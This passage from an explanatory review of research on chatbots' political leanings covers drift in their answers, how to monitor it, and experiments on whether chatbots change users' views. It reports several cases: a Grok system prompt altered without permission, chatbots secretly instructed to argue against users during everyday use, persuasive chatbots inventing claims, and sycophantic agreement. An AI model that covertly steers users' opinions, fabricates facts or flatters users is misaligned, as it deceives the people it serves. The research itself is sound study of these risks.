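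However, a forum comment offers weak evidence that OpenAI's models have moved left since GPT-4o. The commenter, responding to the LessWrong critique *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, says that GPT-5.6 is the furthest left of current models on the Political Compass, while GPT-4o is among the most moderate. But in the American voter survey, GPT-4o was to the left of the average strong Democrat, which leaves less room for later models to be further left. This disagreement about GPT-4o shows that the choice of test can change the apparent direction of drift, because it changes the starting point.

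Judging from these results, mainstream chatbots other than Grok have probably moved slightly to the right in some periods, partly by becoming more cautious. There is no good evidence of a large or steady shift.

### How the average answer can move

All these studies follow particular models. The average political answer that people receive also depends on which chatbots they use:

average = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + s₃p₃ + …

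Here p is a chatbot's position and s is its share of all the political answers people receive. New versions and changed instructions alter p, and s changes when users switch chatbots.

The average answer can shift overnight if a company makes a new version the default for everyone, or if someone changes the model's instructions. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's system prompt without permission in May 2025, and Grok repeated the idea in public until xAI removed the warning.

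Instructions may shift a chatbot's political balance without mentioning politics. The LessWrong critique tested the Washington Post's instructions one at a time, and "Do not give the essay a title" seemed to affect the balance more than the required reading level did, though the difference was within the margin of error. The likely reason is the word "essay", which may encourage a model to argue for one side. A company could therefore shift its chatbot's political answers by accident while adjusting their style.

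Switching can have a large effect even if no chatbot changes. Suppose one chatbot is at +1 and all the others are at −1. If the one on the right supplies 5 percent of political answers, the average is

0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.9

If its share grows to 20 percent, the average becomes

0.80 × (−1) + 0.20 × 1 = −0.6

The average has moved 0.3 to the right, although every model gives the same answers as before. Without any switching, all the other chatbots would have to move right by about 0.32 to produce the same shift. Testing each model before and after would correctly show no drift, but people would still get more right-leaning answers overall.

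The average can even move right while every chatbot moves left. If each one shifts left by 0.1 as the switching takes place, the new positions are −1.1 and +0.9, and the average is

0.80 × (−1.1) + 0.20 × 0.9 = −0.70

which is still to the right of −0.9.

Only the companies have the data needed to estimate the real average. Polls show how many people use each chatbot, but not how many political questions they ask it. The 8 percent of American adults who used Grok in February 2026 might receive much more or much less than 8 percent of the political answers. Many people also use several chatbots, so Grok's share of political questions could grow even if its number of users didn't.

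The average also doesn't show who receives the new answers. In the example, 15 percent of the answers move from −1 to +1 and the rest stay the same, which raises the average by 0.3 no matter who receives them. If the new answers go to people already on the right, those people may be hearing their own views repeated, whereas people on the left would be hearing unfamiliar ones.

### What regular monitoring would have to hold fixed

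TrackingAI, a website created by Maxim Lott, regularly asks different chatbots the Political Compass questions. Metaxa and Engler's AI Watchman project tracks refusals instead of political positions. Every week, it gives models the same Wikipedia text about hundreds of social issues and asks them to repeat it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports refusal rates of 1.2 to 3.9 percent in September 2025.

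Weekly checks can catch changes that an annual study would miss. While the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication in September 2025, GPT-5 refused abortion-related text more often, then returned to its usual rate a week later. Metaxa and Engler note that the timing doesn't prove a connection.

A tracker has to keep the questions, their wording, the answer options and the language the same. It should use either the consumer app or the API throughout, because the two can give very different answers. It also needs accounts with the same location and no stored history. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that ChatGPT's memory moves answers slightly toward the user's party, so answers from a test account that builds up a history could shift even if the model hasn't changed. Web search is harder to control. Running the questions with search on and off would help show whether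 a change came from the model or from the news.

The scoring also has to stay the same. Many studies use an AI model to judge whether an answer leans left or right, and a new version of that model may score identical answers differently. If the model labels answers by the parties' current positions, a change in those positions can also look like a change in the chatbot's answers. For example, most Republicans criticised tariffs before Trump, according to the LessWrong critique.

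A locked version of a model, which the developer identifies by date and doesn't update, can reveal such problems by serving as a control. If the live chatbot seems to move right by 0.3 while a locked version tested in the same week moves by 0.2, most of the apparent drift probably comes from the judge, the search results or some other part of the test. Aksoy and colleagues recommend locked versions so that researchers know exactly which models they are comparing. But a tracker can't rely on locked versions alone, because most people use the live product.

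A good tracker needs many questions as well as many repetitions. If a model picks the left-wing answer half the time, 20 repetitions of one question give a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Averaging the results over 200 such questions reduces the margin to about 1.5 points. The tracker could then detect a small overall drift, but only a large change on any single question.

Asking five chatbots 200 questions 20 times a week, in just one language, would produce more than a million answers a year. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to give researchers cheaper access, and they want legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits by the companies they study.

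Researchers should store those answers in full, since later researchers may have better ways to score them or different questions to ask. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) recorded models' answers throughout the campaign but mostly combined answers from different dates in its analysis. Other researchers could use its archive to study drift during the campaign.

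## Do conversations with chatbots change users' views, and in which direction?

Researchers have run two kinds of experiment to test whether chatbots change users' views. In steered experiments, they instruct a chatbot to argue for one side, while in unsteered experiments they let it answer as it normally would. Steered chatbots can move people several points to the left or to the right. Unsteered chatbots have had little or no effect, and where researchers did find a shift, it was to the left.

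Only the unsteered experiments can show which way a chatbot's ordinary answers move people. In a steered experiment, the researchers choose the direction, so a shift to the right shows only that a chatbot can persuade people to move right.

### Chatbots with no instruction to persuade

Aldahoul and colleagues tested both kinds of chatbot in one preregistered experiment. Each of the 1,523 American participants considered four policy proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they were randomly assigned either to discuss it with a chatbot for three minutes or to see no chatbot. They then said whether they supported or opposed it.

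The researchers had already measured the models' positions on each topic and picked models from both ends of the range. On gun control, for example, the conservative-leaning models included Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the liberal-leaning ones included GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In the steered conversations, the model had a hidden instruction to argue its side. In the unsteered ones, the instruction was only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

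The table shows how each kind of conversation changed the odds that a person would choose the conservative side, compared with having no conversation or a deliberately balanced one. The last column converts this into a probability for someone otherwise equally likely to choose either side.

| Conversation | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, conservative-leaning model | 0.97 | 49% |
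| Unsteered, liberal-leaning model | 0.99 | 50% |
| Steered to the conservative side | 2.16 | 68% |
| Steered to the liberal side | 0.65 | 39% |

On average, conversations in the study moved people 3.5 percentage points toward the model's position. This headline figure combines steered conversations, which had a large effect, with unsteered ones, which had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). Steering added 10.6 points. The 3.5-point average therefore doesn't measure the influence of an ordinary chatbot.

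The experiment can't rule out a small effect. At the upper end of the margin of error, an undecided person would be about 4 points more likely to take the conservative side after an unsteered talk with a conservative-leaning model than after one with a liberal-leaning model. The average effect across everyone would be smaller, because most people have already decided.

The unsteered models may also have barely expressed their positions. Of their conversations, 50 percent ended on the side the model had taken in the earlier tests, the rate expected by chance, compared with 60 percent of the steered conversations. As with the Political Compass, positions that appear in forced answers may not appear in conversation.

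Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) did find a shift when people read about unfamiliar history. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's account and others read one by GPT-4o. They then gave their views on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these views from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

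The average score was 3.47 among people who read Wikipedia and 3.57 among those who read GPT-4o's default summaries. All the summaries were factually accurate, so the difference came from framing and emphasis. The effect was small, about 0.14 standard deviations, and not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Those groups are smaller, so this doesn't contradict the overall result.

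In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Karell, one of the researchers, says the team would probably have found no effect if it had chosen famous events such as the attacks of September 11, 2001, because people already have firm views about them. The participants also read a finished text instead of having a conversation. The experiment had no group that read nothing, so it shows only that people who read GPT-4o's summaries ended up further left than people who read Wikipedia's.

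An older experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), found a shift in views on a subject everyone knew about, the 2024 presidential election. The researchers recruited 935 registered American voters when Joe Biden was still Donald Trump's expected opponent, and 695 of them exchanged five messages with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, all now long out of date. The models were told to discuss the candidates' policies but not to persuade anyone. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after the conversation.

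Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points out of 100. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral participants. Among Biden supporters it stayed at 93.1, partly because many had already given him all 100 points. The other 240 participants wrote down their own thoughts about politics instead of using a chatbot. Biden gained 1.5 points more among people who used Llama 3 than in this group, 1.7 more with Claude 3 and 2.3 more with GPT-4.

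All three models favoured Biden in the conversations, but that may not be why people's views changed. GPT-4 favoured him least and had the largest estimated effect, though the differences between the models could be due to chance. Some participants said the chatbot had told them things they didn't know. Learning about a president's policies might improve opinions of him even if the source is balanced.

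The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran an experiment that helps separate the effect of information from the effect of the chatbot. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in Britain each researched two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and others used a search engine. Everyone rated political statements on all four topics before and after.

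After researching a topic, people agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, but the shift was almost the same in the chatbot and search groups. Without the search group, the researchers might have concluded that chatbots move people to the left. The similar shifts suggest instead that reading about the topics changed people's views, whichever tool they used. The comparison is imperfect because search engines now show AI summaries, so some people in the search group may have read AI text too.

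### Why the unsteered results differ

These four results are more consistent than they seem, because the experiments compared chatbots with different things. Potter's comparison group got no new information, so that experiment measures the combined effect of the information and any slant in it. The British experiment gave both groups information and found no difference between them. Shu and colleagues also gave both groups information but found a difference, so theirs is the best evidence that a chatbot's slant can have an effect by itself.

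Familiarity with the subject probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Most Americans have opinions about guns and immigration, which three minutes of ordinary conversation didn't change, but few have opinions about a strike in 1919. A steered experiment in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) fits this pattern. Its control, a neutral version of GPT-3.5, moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on two obscure topics that liberals tend to support. One was the Lacey Act, a conservation law from 1900, which some people may have supported simply because they had found out what it does.

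Whether a study detects a shift can also depend on how it measures opinion. Suppose a conversation moves everyone 2 points to the left on a 100-point scale. A question that allows only "support" or "oppose" detects this only in people who were within 2 points of switching. If that is 1 person in 100, the result moves by 1 percentage point. Aldahoul and colleagues used this kind of question, while the experiments that found a shift used finer scales.

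The results are therefore compatible with ordinary chatbots moving people slightly to the left on subjects they know little about and having almost no effect on familiar ones. The evidence for the slight leftward effect is thin, though, because it comes mainly from one model's summaries of two historical events.

### Chatbots told to argue for one side

When researchers tell a chatbot to take a side, the effects are larger and go in both directions. Besides asking for opinions, Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans play a mayor who divides a budget among four services. Participants proposed a budget, discussed it with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, and then set a final budget. Nobody told them that the chatbot might be biased. The table shows, in percentage points, how participants changed their budgets after talking to a chatbot with the opposite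 political leaning.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes were in the direction the chatbot favoured. Four differed significantly from the changes made by people who used the neutral chatbot: education in both parties, veterans among Democrats and public safety among Republicans. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the budget, and people who want advice may be easier to influence than people defending a view.

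Two large studies followed in December 2025. In the first, published in *Nature*, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots campaign for candidates in three real elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main results. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward him. In Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about 10 points.

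The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher. The bigger American effect for Harris may have occurred because Trump voters were more open to persuasion that autumn or because the model was better at arguing for Harris, so it doesn't show that chatbots naturally pull people left.

Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift was on a ballot measure rather than a candidate, among about 500 people who talked to a chatbot about legalising psychedelics in Massachusetts. This is another sign that people are easier to persuade on questions they have thought less about.

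The second study appeared in *Science*. An earlier version, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), describes experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model for an average of nine minutes. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.1.

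These figures combine movement to the left and to the right, because the researchers chose a politically balanced set of issues and told the models which position to argue for. Grok's 9.1 points show that it can persuade people, but not that it makes them more conservative.

The study is more informative about what makes a chatbot persuasive. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, so the results of the history experiment may not apply to conversations.

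Another experiment by Luettgau and colleagues provides only weak evidence that steering doesn't work. They told GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic, and among 1,711 people it changed beliefs no more than the ordinary version did. But the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side, and the main comparison was whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

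### More false claims for candidates on the right

Lin and colleagues also fact-checked the chatbots' arguments. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the candidate on the right (Trump, Pierre Poilievre in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland), despite instructions to stick to facts.

An AI model did the checking, so the result could reflect that model's political lean. The researchers addressed this by comparing its judgments with those of professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the difference in accuracy between left and right. Gordon Pennycook, one of the senior researchers, told Waldron that the difference resembles a pattern on social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information. A model that has learned from such material may repeat it when asked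 to argue for the same side. Still, three candidates are too few to show that chatbots would be less accurate when defending right-wing policies in general.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Rand suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing others. None of this shows that chatbots make more errors in favour of the right when nobody asks them to campaign.

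### How long the effects last

Some of the change lasts at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about half of the effect remained in the British study and a third in the American part of Lin's.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found somewhat more lasting effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support for this and similar policies rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points of that increase (57 percent) remained after five weeks. About a third of the participants did not complete the second survey.

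All of these figures come from steered chatbots. The three studies, by Aldahoul, Fisher and Shu and their respective colleagues, measured opinions only right after the conversation or reading, so nobody knows whether the slight shift in Shu and colleagues' study lasted even a day.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift toward Harris as roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But comparing separate studies can be misleading because they involve different candidates, questions and participants. Chen and colleagues made the comparison directly by randomly assigning people to a chatbot, a video or an unrelated task.

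In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, the video was a three-minute talk by a teacher who had taught students without legal immigration status. It raised support by 0.35 points, almost exactly as much as the chatbot did. The second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of restrooms, and a $15 minimum wage, with the persuasion on the minimum wage favoring the conservative position of opposing it. On average, the advertisements were slightly more persuasive than the chatbot, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale, but the share of people who supported the position did not differ.

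So a steered chatbot was about as persuasive as a good advertisement, at least with early 2025 models and people who had agreed to pay attention. The difference from the 2016 and 2020 advertisements probably looks larger because those were about presidential candidates, and most voters had already made up their minds about the candidates.

### A hidden instruction in everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes while its owner secretly steers it. They built a chatbot service that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Before the experiment began, 3,160 registered voters in three American states used the service for four weeks.

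For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was told to do this only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. Everyone else used the same chatbot without the instruction. At the end, some of those people had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

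| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The hidden effect was barely statistically significant on the main scale and not significant on the yes-or-no question. One reason is that basic income seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4 percent of the steered group's conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more chances to raise it.

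Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, however. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who encountered the arguments moved by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is probably much less convincing than several minutes of argument.

Neither side of the basic income issue had a consistent advantage. The hidden arguments seemed to work better in favour of basic income (0.057 standard deviations) than against it (0.022), but in the open conversations the arguments against it worked better (0.42, compared with 0.22). Users in the steered group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

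### Warnings about bias

A chatbot is less persuasive when people believe it is biased against their party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) describes an experiment run in December 2025 and January 2026 with 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to change participants' minds while remaining truthful.

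Before the conversation, some people read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favour the other party. The strongest warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with Trump for Democrats and with Nancy Pelosi for Republicans. On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest one, so the strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The share of people who completely changed their minds was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with the strongest one.

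People who saw that warning wrote more and argued more. The effect was similar for both parties, but almost three-quarters of the persuasion remained. The warning also had a drawback, because it made people more resistant to arguments that most economists would accept.

In the earlier experiment by Fisher and colleagues, by contrast, participants who recognised that their chatbot was biased changed their views about as much as those who didn't. The warning experiment is better evidence on this point because participants received warnings at random, whereas those who noticed the bias in Fisher's experiment may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how easily they changed their minds. The experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues also suggests that party loyalty matters, because people changed their views less when the model argued against their own party, although the researchers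 had not expected this and want to see it repeated.

### Has an ordinary chatbot moved users to the right?

None of these experiments found that an unsteered chatbot moved its users to the right on average. Aldahoul and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they included unsteered models whose measured positions were conservative. People who talked to these models were no more likely to choose the conservative side than people who didn't. In the history experiment, readers moved right relative to Wikipedia only when GPT-4o had instructions to write from a conservative perspective. Their average score in that case was 3.36, and most of the effect was among people who were already conservative.

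Some individuals did move right. Potter and colleagues describe Trump supporters who became more committed to him after a conversation they considered left-wing. In a British survey by Luettgau and colleagues, 37 percent of those who felt a chatbot had influenced their political outlook said the influence was conservative, and 63 percent said it was liberal. People are poor judges of what changed their minds, though, so the survey is weak evidence of an effect. Burn-Murdoch found that Grok nudged most users to the right, but those users were simulated.

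The main gap in the experiments also concerns Grok. Aldahoul and colleagues used Grok 4.3 as one of their conservative-leaning models on gun control and policing, but they gave it their own instructions and combined its results with those of other models. Consumers use Grok with xAI's instructions. If those instructions favour one side, xAI is steering what looks to the user like an ordinary conversation.

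The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is the nearest equivalent, and it suggests that the effect on any one issue would be small. But it covered a single policy, whereas a developer's instructions could affect answers on many subjects. Every group also used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how using an ordinary one for eight weeks affects people's views. Finding out whether Grok moves its users to the right would take a randomised experiment of similar length that compared the consumer version of Grok with another chatbot and with no chatbot.

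## Could these effects move the opinion of a whole country?

A chatbot could shift a country's opinion by moving each user slightly, if it had enough users and pushed most of them the same way. Nobody has measured such a shift, and two analyses from 2026 suggest opposite effects. A simulation in the Financial Times predicts that chatbots will draw people toward the centre, while a study of Reddit reports that comments by liberals and conservatives grew further apart after ChatGPT appeared. In both cases, the method may have produced much of the result.

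### The Financial Times simulation

Burn-Murdoch published his analysis on 28 March 2026. Language Log notes that it draws on the Cooperative Election Study, the American survey that Aldahoul and colleagues also used. He had earlier used these data to argue that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post on social media. He now wanted to know whether chatbots had the opposite effect.

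The fullest description of Burn-Murdoch's method comes from a critic, the organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch, in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users. He gave half of them beliefs based on the survey data and the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He calculated each user's final position as a weighted average, with 80 percent of the weight on the user's initial position and 20 percent on the chatbot's response.

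Grok's answers pulled users toward the centre-right, which moved most people to the right but moved committed conservatives toward the centre. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek pulled users toward the centre-left by similar amounts, which moved most people slightly to the left and those on the far left toward the centre. The chatbots also almost never agreed with conspiratorial claims, such as a link between vaccines and autism, which are more common among people who post on social media than among the public.

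### What the 80/20 rule implies

If a user starts at x and the chatbot's position is m, the user's new position is

0.8x + 0.2m

The average opinion therefore moves 20 percent of the way toward the chatbot's position. The distance between any two users shrinks to 80 percent of what it was, so the variance of opinion falls to 0.8², or 64 percent, of its original value. Opinions converge like this whatever the chatbot's position, even if it is at the far right of the scale and moves everyone to the right.

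The formula therefore guarantees convergence whenever a chatbot gives everyone the same answer, whatever the data. The simulation did measure where the chatbots' answers fell and how much they varied from user to user.

Convergence also requires everyone to use the same chatbot, or chatbots with similar positions. Suppose people at −0.2 use a chatbot at −0.8, and people at +0.2 use one at +0.8. Under the formula, the two groups move to −0.32 and +0.32, so the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.64. Burn-Murdoch says his result holds after accounting for partisan differences in who uses which chatbot, which suggests those differences are not yet large enough to widen the gap.

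### The criticism and the nearest thing to a reply

Rosen-Birch's best objection is that Burn-Murdoch based the 20 percent on chatbots that were told to persuade, while ordinary chatbots are not trying to change minds. The figure comes from the large British persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It might be reasonable for a chatbot that is trying to persuade, since someone who starts at 50 on a 100-point scale, hears a case for 100 and moves 10 points has covered a fifth of the distance. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that extra training for persuasion made the study's chatbots up to 51 percent more convincing, and certain prompts made them up to 27 percent more convincing. In the American experiment with chatbots that were not told to persuade, the shift was too small to detect.

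The 20 percent figure is also implausible for regular users. If every conversation closed 20 percent of the remaining gap between a person and the chatbot, and the effects lasted, ten conversations would move the person 89 percent of the way to the chatbot's position.

Rosen-Birch also objects that one language model persuading another is weak evidence of how people change their minds. This is true, but it matters less than it seems to, because the simulated users only had to draw out the chatbots' answers, and the formula calculated the change in opinion. His complaint that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy is weaker still, because Burn-Murdoch reports that the chatbots steered hardline partisans away from extreme views on average, even when they had information about a user's politics.

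Burn-Murdoch doesn't seem to have replied to Rosen-Birch in print, but he did discuss his data on Bluesky with the British political blogger behind From Arse to Elbow, who describes the exchange in *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026). The blogger had noticed that the charts put most Americans left of centre, with the largest group at the left extreme. From the exchange, the blogger concluded that the questions were designed to separate Democratic from Republican voters, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly Barack Obama's position. If so, a chatbot that moves people "away from the extreme" may just be moving ordinary Democrats away from Obama's views.

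*DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment with real people, offers a better test of convergence. It had 4,088 Americans talk to six models and compared the results with those of deliberative polls, in which citizens study an issue and discuss it before answering. The polls had narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican, but the chatbot conversations showed no sign of doing so. Under the 80/20 rule, a chatbot that answered everyone alike would have closed a fifth of that gap, and a study this large would probably have detected the change. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than their main results.

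Chatbots may be more effective at reducing polarisation when they are built to do so. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) reports that AI reduced polarisation in two preregistered experiments with representative American samples.

### From one conversation to a national average

Sycophancy is easy to add to the formula. Suppose the chatbot moves a fraction s of the way from its default position toward each user before answering. The user's shift is then

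0.2 × (1 − s) × (m − x)

Setting s = 0 gives the original rule. At s = 0.5, the average moves half as far, and the variance falls only to 81 percent of its starting value. At s = 1, the chatbot repeats the user's own view and nothing changes. Agreeing with people therefore slows convergence in this model, and their views move apart only if s is greater than 1, which means the chatbot's answer is more extreme than the user's own view. At s = 1.5, the variance rises to 121 percent.

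The effect on a whole country is the average user's shift multiplied by the share of people exposed and by the share of the effect that lasts. The invented example below uses a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The chatbot is at +0.5, and the people who discuss politics with it average −0.1, so the gap is 0.6.

| Step | Shift to the right |
|---|---|
| Users move 20% of the way to the chatbot | 0.12 |
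| The chatbot moves halfway toward each user | 0.06 |
| One adult in ten discusses politics with it | 0.006 |
| 40% of the effect lasts | 0.0024 |

The national shift is a fiftieth of the figure in the first row. If opinions have a standard deviation of 1 and the country is evenly divided, about one voter in a thousand changes sides. That could decide an extremely close election, but no ordinary poll would detect it. If the true weight for an ordinary chatbot is 2 percent instead of 20, the national shift is a tenth as large.

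Repetition adds less if the effects fade, so how long they last matters at least as much as how large they are at first. Suppose users have one such conversation a month. If 40 percent of any shift survives until the next conversation, their lasting shift levels off at about 0.038, compared with 0.024 after a single conversation. If 90 percent survives, it levels off at about 0.28, nearly half the gap.

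The evidence on repetition is limited. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues surveyed participants weekly and found no clear sign that the effect grew. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for the subject saw the hidden arguments 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their views did not change more. In a separate test, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

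Exposure is probably low as well. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.3 million conversations, mostly requests for information or help with a text. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting. Someone who has 20 conversations a week would average about one a week on politics, broadly defined. Political conversations are probably spread much less evenly than that, with most coming from people who already follow politics closely and are hard to persuade.

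*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce existing habits than to change public opinion in a lasting way.

### The Reddit study

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that chatbots push people apart. It analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in Reddit's largest political forum. It compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns.

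Each comment received a slant score from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), based on whether its phrases were more common in Democrats' or Republicans' speeches in Congress in 2021. After the launch, comments by liberal-leaning authors moved left by 0.003 and those by conservative-leaning authors moved right by about 0.003. Comments by authors classed as neutral moved left by about a tenth as much. Most comments score so close to zero that a shift of 0.003 would move a typical one into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

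Wang and colleagues caution that they measured what people wrote, so the results don't show that anyone's beliefs changed. There are also good reasons to doubt that ChatGPT caused the change in their writing.

The most serious problem is that the study sorted authors into liberal and conservative groups by the average score of their comments from June to the end of November 2021, which includes the comparison year's "before" period of September to November. Some authors would have landed in the liberal group partly because they happened to use a few Democratic phrases that autumn. Their scores would then drift back toward normal in the winter. The invented figures below show this effect in a group of authors whose usual score stays at −0.002.

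| | Autumn | Winter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 (comparison year) | −0.005 | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| 2022–23 (ChatGPT's launch) | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0 |
| Estimated effect of ChatGPT | | | −0.003 |

The authors seem to have moved left although their writing never changed. For conservatives, the same error would produce a false shift to the right. This false shift would be largest among people who rarely comment, because a few phrases can decide their average, and it would appear suddenly at the launch date, because the sorting period ends almost exactly a year earlier. Wang and colleagues report all these patterns. Among liberals, for instance, the shift was about four times larger for less active authors than for active ones. This doesn't prove that the whole result is an error, but the researchers could find out by sorting authors using only comments from June to August 2021.

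They did repeat the analysis with false launch dates, which should show no effect. Using the date of the November 2022 midterm elections, they found no significant change among less active authors, which is evidence against the elections as the cause. But when they moved the date six months earlier, these authors shifted in the opposite direction, so the method can produce a shift even without a new chatbot.

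The slant score is also a crude measure of opinion, because it counts phrases regardless of what the writer says about them. "Gas prices" and "voter ID laws" are Republican phrases, so a liberal who attacks voter ID laws scores as more conservative. The scores can also shift when the news changes, even if nobody's views do. Wang and colleagues checked the score against seven other automated measures and found positive but modest correlations.

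A score of zero doesn't mean that an author is a centrist, either. Neutral authors make up 59.4 percent of the sample but wrote only 17.9 percent of the comments, so many of them probably never used a phrase on the list. The slight leftward shift among neutral authors is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT moved moderates to the left.

### Did AI write the comments?

Wang and colleagues attribute the polarisation to sycophancy. Comments that looked AI-written moved toward the position of whatever they were replying to. The researchers argue that such comments would reinforce each side's views, since people on Reddit mostly reply to those they agree with.

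This explanation depends on recognising AI-written comments, and the researchers used a detector from 2019. It gave the average comment only a 28.6 percent probability of being human, although three of the four periods in the study came before ChatGPT. The researchers then labelled the lowest-scoring 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted, which would label 30 percent even if nobody had used AI.

The labelled comments were also longer. A long reply can repeat more of the vocabulary of the post above it, so a long human reply to a post about gas prices would also seem to move toward the post's position. The data end three months after ChatGPT's launch, when people were still discovering it. Even if the effect was real, it may not apply to today's models or their much larger group of users.

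### Chatbots that agree with their users

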